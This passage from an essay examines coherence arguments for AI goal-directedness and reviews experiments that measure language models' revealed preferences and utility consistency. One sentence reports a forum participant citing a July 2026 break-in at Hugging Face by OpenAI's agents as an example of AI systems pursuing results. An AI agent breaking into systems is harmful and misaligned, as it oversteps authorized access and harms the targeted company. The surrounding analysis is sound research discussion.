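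Her example is a program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it could have had for $5. Some utility function ranks this sequence of choices first. But if the program actually wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, then the program and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses.

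Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably move once the couple has settled the argument.

Grace expects systems to resolve conflicts between their preferences in unsurprising ways. A system that will buy a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sell it for ten loses five blue balls each time it does both. It is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of trades. Systems that reform themselves should therefore waste less and pursue their goals more effectively. A page Grace wrote for AI Impacts lists the conditions for such reform. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the likely losses must be large enough to matter, and the prospect of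 those losses must motivate it to become more consistent.

Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is. She notes that after hundreds of thousands of years, people still make the choices Allais described, although he would have denied that those choices need correcting.

In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah agreed with much of this. Grace had distinguished weak goals, meaning some drive toward something at least sometimes, from strong goals, meaning the consistent and effective pursuit of results. Shah accepted that coherence arguments can explain how a system might move from weak goals to strong ones. He had meant that intelligence alone doesn't give a system even weak goals, and he questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. They agreed that the pressure toward coherence probably doesn't affect a system with no goals.

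Ngo raises a harder problem in the same discussion. Grace distinguishes preferences from behavior, but she falls back on defining a preference as a tendency to act in favor of certain results across many circumstances. Ngo concludes that nobody yet knows what it means for a real system to be a maximizer in her sense. He compares utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when the points run out, and designers can prove theorems about them. Real people can also be healthy or die, but a doctor would learn nothing about livers by trying to build an artificial one with as many health points as possible.

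Daniel Kokotajlo answered that health points would greatly help doctors if they predicted how much harm each injury does. Ngo agreed that they could help doctors decide whom to treat first, and compared this with the way economists use utility. But he objects to using utility to understand how a system works inside or how to build one. This distinction is fair, because economists can test Ben's purchases against a single ranking without knowing anything about his brain, while Grace's prediction that a system will reform itself depends on what happens inside it.

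Ronny Fernandez tried to define goals by how well they help an observer predict a system's behavior. A chess program seems to have a goal because the easiest way to guess its next move is to ask what would help it win. For the twitching robot, a much shorter program that only prints "twitch" predicts just as well as one that models the whole world and a utility function. The test separates the two cases well, but Shah objected that it partly measures the observer's ignorance. Some of his relatives understand their laptops best by attributing goals to them, but that gives them no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world.

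### Selection by markets and by training

Grace describes three possible routes for pressure toward coherence. The system may reform itself, the process that produces it may favor coherence, or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. Economists had used an argument about competition long before, to answer critics who said that managers don't calculate how to maximize profit. In 1950 Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. An observer who knows this can predict where cars will still be moving after a day, even though no driver chose that road for a reason. Alchian thought economists could similarly predict which kinds of firm would survive, without assuming that anyone had aimed at profit.

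Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize their returns. He argued that firms that come close to maximizing, whether by calculation, habit or luck, prosper and expand, while the others lose money and eventually close. Economists can therefore treat the survivors as maximizers.

Like Grace, Alchian and Friedman make a claim about which behavior will become common, without claiming that any behavior is impossible. But their argument has an advantage over hers, because markets select for profit, which economists can name and measure, while coherence on its own favors no particular goal. A company would get rid of the twitching robot because it does no useful work, even though it scores perfectly on Shah's function. Selection can therefore exclude history-based functions that coherence allows, but it does so because of what the selectors want.

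Alchian's version also supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman's. A firm survives if it makes a profit and keeps up with its actual rivals, even if it could make a larger profit. If all its rivals are wasteful, it can be wasteful too. Similarly, companies may keep an AI system that contradicts itself if it is better than the alternatives. Its inconsistencies may last for a long time if they rarely do harm or appear only in situations that did not occur in training.

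The debate has since moved toward training. In the discussion of Shah's post, a defender of the coherence argument complained in 2026 that the objection about histories misses the point. Developers train systems by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earns a higher score more common. Scores usually depend on later results, so a system that runs in circles scores badly, and training should remove any preference for doing so. As an example of systems pursuing results in practice, the defender cited the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Another participant replied that this is a good argument, but that it adds a premise the original lacked, that the system's preferences are about results.

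Other defenders now argue that long tasks require coherence, whatever the system is like inside. A program that needs a thousand steps to finish a job must direct most of them toward the same end, or it will undo its own work. Skeptics answer that the same language model may pursue different ends in different runs, depending on its instructions. The defenders' claim is ambiguous in the same way as Boland's premise. It could mean that each run has some goal, possibly a different one each time, which rules out very little. It could also mean that the system has one underlying goal across all runs, which rules out a great deal, but success at long tasks is only weak evidence for that.

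Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lacks evidence and relies on "vague theoretical arguments." They have an interest in the matter, since critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world. But the complaint is fair against any coherence argument that allows all history-based functions, because no evidence could count for or against its conclusion. It is less fair against the argument from training, which can be tested. If training makes systems care about results, a trained system should rank the same results in the same order when researchers change the menu or the wording of the question. Researchers have begun to check this on language models.

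## Keeping the assumption, or fixing the goal, when studying AI systems

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car, and it answered "A" whichever option they listed first. Researchers who follow Popper would keep assuming that this answer suits the model's aims and information, and would look for a better account of those aims. Researchers who follow Stigler and Becker would fix the goal in advance, such as gaining as much wealth as possible, and explain odd answers by the model's options, information and costs. Both policies guide the search for explanations, but neither is useful unless something limits which explanations researchers may give.

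### Splitting behavior into a goal and a planner

AI researchers met this problem when they tried to write programs that learn what people want by watching them. In reinforcement learning, a program's scores come from a reward function that its developers write. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the full set of reward functions that make a given behavior optimal, and treats degeneracy, the fact that many reward functions fit the same behavior, as a key issue. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behavior optimal, just as any purchase is a best choice for a shopper who doesn't care what he buys. Early programs therefore chose the reward function under which the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

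Those programs assumed that people behave optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They divided a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes the person's skills and biases. They showed that even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out the two parts, because any reward function fits any behavior if the planner is suitable. They proved this using a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behavior in question.

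Observing more of a program's behavior doesn't help identify its goal. A chess program that tries to win and always picks the best move for that goal plays the same games as one that tries to lose and always picks the worst move for that goal. This matters if another program is supposed to help achieve the goal, because a helper that acts on the wrong reward function may do at least half as badly as the worst possible helper.

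Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description, and they argued that this favors useless descriptions. One such description combines a reward for whatever the person does, as in Shah's formula, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. It needs hardly more code than the behavior itself. They conjecture that a description people would accept as reasonable is longer. It has to include, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

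Armstrong and Mindermann's basic theorem has two parts, one for each policy. A follower of Popper fixes the planner by assuming appropriate action and looks for a goal, and the theorem guarantees that some goal will fit any behavior the planner could produce. A follower of Stigler and Becker fixes the goal and looks for limits on knowledge and skill, and the theorem guarantees that some planner will fit. They conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Broome reached a similar conclusion about which differences between options should count.

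The theorem applies to observers who have only behavior as evidence. Researchers studying an AI system may also know how developers trained it and how much computation it did before answering.

### Budget experiments on GPT

The first revealed preference tests of a language model did not specify a goal. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, a test much like the one Choi and colleagues gave the Dutch panel. They told the model to act as a human decision-maker and divide 100 points between two goods whose prices changed from round to round. The goods were two risky assets, a payment today and one in a month, a payment to itself and one to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Each run had 25 rounds, and they did 100 runs for each pair of goods. They also tested 347 Americans.

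They then changed how the task was presented. In one variation, they gave the prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets the same. In another, they listed eleven divisions of the points and asked the model to pick one.

| Average efficiency index | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
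| GPT, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT, eleven listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

Under the standard wording, GPT was more consistent than people on an index where 1 means no measurable inconsistency. The test was demanding, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But rewording the prices made GPT much less consistent, and people less consistent by a smaller amount. In the social task, the rewording led GPT to buy relatively more of a good when it was more expensive.

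A high score doesn't require much deliberation, since a program that always spends 50 points on each good gets a perfect 1. GPT wasn't following exactly this rule. The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated imply that it spent roughly twice as many points on the cheaper good when the other cost twice as much. But they suspect that when the task looked unfamiliar, GPT fell back on common phrases such as "50-50 split", which would lead it to a midpoint, or "all or nothing", which would lead it to the first or last option on a list.

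GPT-3.5 is an old model, but later work has also found that the wording of the prompt matters. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling models to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made their choices much less consistent. Chen and colleagues had found no such effect when they told GPT to act as someone of a particular age, sex or education. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

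### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, usually ten times, and reversed the order of the options.

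Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a range of utilities with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model picks the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted answers that the researchers held back, and predicted them more accurately for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas answering by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of them. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have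 emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense."

"Utility Engineering" estimated an average utility for each of 500 outcomes from a model's answers, rather than fixing the goal in advance, and then checked those estimates against the model's other answers to the same kind of question. A model that answered at random would have failed this check, so passing it supports the claim that some ranking fits the model's answers in this setting. It gives little evidence about which ranking to expect from a new model, or whether the ranking affects anything else the model does.

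The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options, rephrased the questions or inserted them into a long software task.

Other changes mattered more. Mazeika and colleagues had used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives, and reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of nationalities with a scale that included a neutral answer, and GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally. Without that answer, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. Mazeika and colleagues could reply that a small preference is still a preference, and that the neutral answer may just be what developers trained the model to give. But the hierarchy would then be a trained habit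 too, and whether an observer sees it or the neutral answer would depend on the scale's wording.

Someone who reran part of the experiment also noticed that the question isn't clearly about making a choice. A model may read it as being about which news would be more welcome. News that an American has recovered from malaria is partly bad, because it suggests that malaria is spreading in America. When the options also stated that the people in the other group would die, the exchange rates moved much closer to one. *Utility Engineering*'s first author accepted that the models don't have a single utility function across all such settings, but maintained that they have utilities in a meaningful sense.

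Language models also make it unusually easy to find a utility function that means nothing. To produce the next token (a word or part of one), a model scores each candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. Economists use the same conversion formula in a standard theory of random choice, so anyone can call the scores utilities. For a single prompt, these utilities always fit, like the function that gives Carla 1 for burning the bill. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats stable preferences as an additional restriction that researchers must test. One requirement is that two labels for the same option should be equally likely.

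Once a researcher fixes what counts as the same item, there can be no utility function that fits a model's judgments. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that judge what a user would want from the user's own description. The test lets each item have any dollar value and requires only that the model's answers about single items and about pairs of offers agree with the same values. Across six language models, no single utility function reproduced the judgments. The judgments were about somebody else's preferences, so they don't show what the models themselves would choose.

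### What remains of Popper's four reasons

Mazeika and colleagues followed Popper's policy when they explained why GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and the car. They proposed that the model was indifferent and answered "A" to express this when forced to choose. If so, a large enough change in the sum should break the tie. Regardless of the order of the options, GPT-4o chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Treating such answers as ties also improved the predictions for many other models.

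This supports Popper's argument that researchers learn more by revising their account of the situation than by dismissing an odd act as irrational. The new explanation led to predictions that could have failed. But a habit of answering "A" whenever two options score about equally would produce the same answers, without being a way of showing anything.

Popper's claim that the principle is close to the truth is harder to apply to AI systems. He could rely on long experience of people mostly acting in ways that suit their aims. For a strong chess program, researchers can rely on its training, which favored moves that led to wins. How closely a language model fits the principle depends on the task. GPT-3.5's choices fitted it almost perfectly when the prices were worded one way and much less well when they were worded another way. If the principle is nearly true only for familiar questions,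 researchers can't assume it in new situations, where they most need to know what a system will do.

Popper also warned that explanations become arbitrary without the principle. The explanation that a model repeats common phrases avoids this problem because it applies to every answer and can be tested on its own. Researchers can count how often "50-50" appears in training text, or reorder the options and see whether the model still picks those at the ends of the list.

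His observation that nearly all rival theories share the principle doesn't hold for language models. Chen and colleagues' suggestion about common phrases doesn't involve aims, and neither does an explanation based on the position of the options. Comparing such a theory with one that attributes goals to the model tests the principle itself.

Popper's policy is therefore a reasonable way to start investigating a trained model, but it can't support the prediction that capable systems will become maximizers. A researcher who follows it assumes that the system acts appropriately whatever it does, and so would find an explanation even for a system that became less coherent with each version. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with capability, which is some evidence for the prediction, but they found this by measurement and didn't rely on the policy.

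### Naming the goal first

Stigler and Becker's policy works best where the goal is known and the limits are measurable. For a chess program, researchers can take winning as the goal and computing time as the limit. If the program plays a bad move after a tenth of a second, they can give it a minute and see whether the move improves. If it does, they can explain the bad move by the lack of time, without assuming that the program's tastes changed.

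The policy is harder to apply to language models. Prices constrain Stigler and Becker's explanations, but a language model doesn't buy anything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that researchers have treated the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the basket. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the prices existed only as numbers in the prompt. The harm that errors cause may be a better substitute for prices because it matters in real decisions.

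Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this idea to medical diagnosis. A model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. A false alarm costs c_FP, and a missed disease costs c_FN. If we ignore deferral, a model that thinks the disease has probability p should diagnose it when

p·c_FN > (1 − p)·c_FP.

If missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose it whenever p is above 20 percent.

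An observer who sees only the diagnosis can't work out how heavily the model weights each kind of error. If the model put the probability of disease at 30 percent, it must have weighted a missed disease at least 2.3 times as heavily as a false alarm. If it put the probability at 60 percent, the same diagnosis is consistent with weighting a false alarm somewhat more heavily than a missed disease. Researchers who can't observe beliefs therefore regain much of the freedom that Stigler and Becker wanted to remove.

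Yamin and colleagues limited this freedom by asking each model for the probability in a separate prompt, then finding the loss function that best explained its decisions. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, children's fevers and infant crying. The decisions were substantially but imperfectly consistent with the fitted loss functions. Asking for the probabilities in other ways did not change the results significantly, though a reported probability may still differ from whatever guides the decision.

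That part of the study inferred the costs from the models' decisions, so it did not fix the goal in advance. But Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use, which is the kind of test that Stigler and Becker's policy needs. All the models struggled to follow the prescribed costs and to describe the costs that explained their own decisions. A researcher who assumes the goal is "minimize these costs" because it is in the prompt would therefore often predict the wrong diagnosis.

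In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) fixed in advance which outcomes should count as better, but not by how much. They used seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, ordered from least to most desirable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the versions, human reviewers flagged problems, and GPT-5.5 checked the order. Models then chose between each version and each of the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If a model ranks the outcomes coherently, it should never pick a better version less often than a worse version of the same outcome when both are compared with the same statement.

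| OpenAI model | Series in the right order, without reasoning | Series in the right order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. A model fails if it picks one version in 90 percent of trials and a better one in 85 percent, even though it usually picks both and its choices don't form a cycle. The test is also lenient, because a model that picks all seven versions every time passes. The results are still far from chance, since seven different rates in random order would be in the right order only once in 5,040 times. Each improvement also changes the wording, so a model that responds more to phrasing than to content will tend to fail.

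A follower of Stigler and Becker could explain the failures by limited computation. The goal stays the same, but a model that has to answer immediately can't work out which outcome better serves that goal. The improvement with reasoning fits this explanation. The results for model size don't fit it as well, because GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini both with and without reasoning. Someone could add that GPT-5.4 is worse at working through such questions, but this is like explaining a difference between two listeners by a skill that nobody has measured.

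Armstrong and Mindermann mention attempts to redefine human biases as the best use of limited computation, but think this would be extremely difficult in practice. Doing so may be easier for AI systems because researchers can set the amount of computation and count the tokens a model produces. The researchers still have to assume how much the system stood to gain from thinking longer. If they can choose that value after each mistake, they can explain any mistake as the best use of limited computation.

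In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first estimated each model's ranking of outcomes, then used it to predict a different kind of behavior. They asked seven language models to choose between outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

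| What the prompts changed | Entry that might be better | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor funds an outcome the model ranks high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do its best, or doesn't | Urged to do its best | 76.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" or "skilled" | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful, or there is no sponsor | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

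The rankings had almost no effect on quality. The 95 percent confidence interval for the high-ranked outcomes ran from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, which includes chance. Urging the models to do their best made a clear difference, which shows that they could write better and that the judges could notice. The result for harmful causes suggests that the models did not ignore what the sponsor would fund.

This is good evidence against the claim that these models write to bring about the outcomes they rank highly. A defender of the claim could say that the models didn't believe any sponsor would pay. Researchers can check that by asking the models or by making the competition more convincing, which makes it a better excuse than an unspecified one. A defender could also name another goal, such as doing what the prompt asks. That goal would explain why instructions mattered and the sponsor's cause didn't,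 but anyone who proposes it after seeing the results needs a new test.

Stigler and Becker also wanted to treat everyone as having the same tastes. Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities were more alike among more capable models, and suspected this was because developers train them on much of the same text. If the utilities are similar enough, researchers could use one model's ranking to predict another's choices. But even a ranking shared by every model would not have predicted the quality of the essays.

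### Rerunning the same model

Dasgupta and colleagues argued that refuting the maximization hypothesis would take complete control of the environment, which they doubted anyone could achieve. Researchers can come much closer with a language model than with people. They can start a fresh copy for every question, they know every character of the prompt, and they can turn the setting for random variation down to zero. If they run the model on their own computers, they also know nobody has changed it between questions. They have less control over a model that a company runs for them. When someone reran part of Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, the same prompt sometimes gave about a 60 percent chance of one answer and sometimes about a 10 percent chance.

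Researchers can give an AI system the same prompt many times, but this can reveal only randomness in its choices. To find an inconsistency, they have to offer different menus of options, and a different menu is a different prompt. Someone who wants to protect the hypothesis that the system maximizes utility can therefore still redescribe the options to make the choices consistent. Controlling the environment removes hidden differences between trials, but researchers must still judge which visible differences matter.

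Broome's rule settles some cases. It treats two options as different only when the difference gives someone a reason to prefer one of them. Stating a price as units per point instead of points per unit gives no reason to buy less meat, so GPT-3.5's choices under the two wordings should be comparable. Saying that the people in the other group will die does make the options different, because that information could reasonably change the model's answer. Allowing a neutral answer adds a new option. If GPT-4o picks it, that alone doesn't contradict its earlier choices between two countries, since the model may have been close to indifferent.

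Baccelli and Mongin's alternative depends on what the person actually prefers. This is harder to apply to a language model, because Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that the model's answers about its preferences would be unreliable. And if researchers treat every response to a change of wording as a preference about wording, no model can fail a test of utility maximization.

Such excuses are still easier to test with a language model, because researchers can rerun it. A defender has to point to particular words in the prompt, whereas someone explaining the diner's choice of stew or salad could always point to a feature of the day that nobody had recorded. If a defender claims that GPT-3.5 really did value meat differently when the price was given in points per unit, researchers can put that phrase into a hundred other questions about meat and see whether the model's choices shift in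 the same direction.
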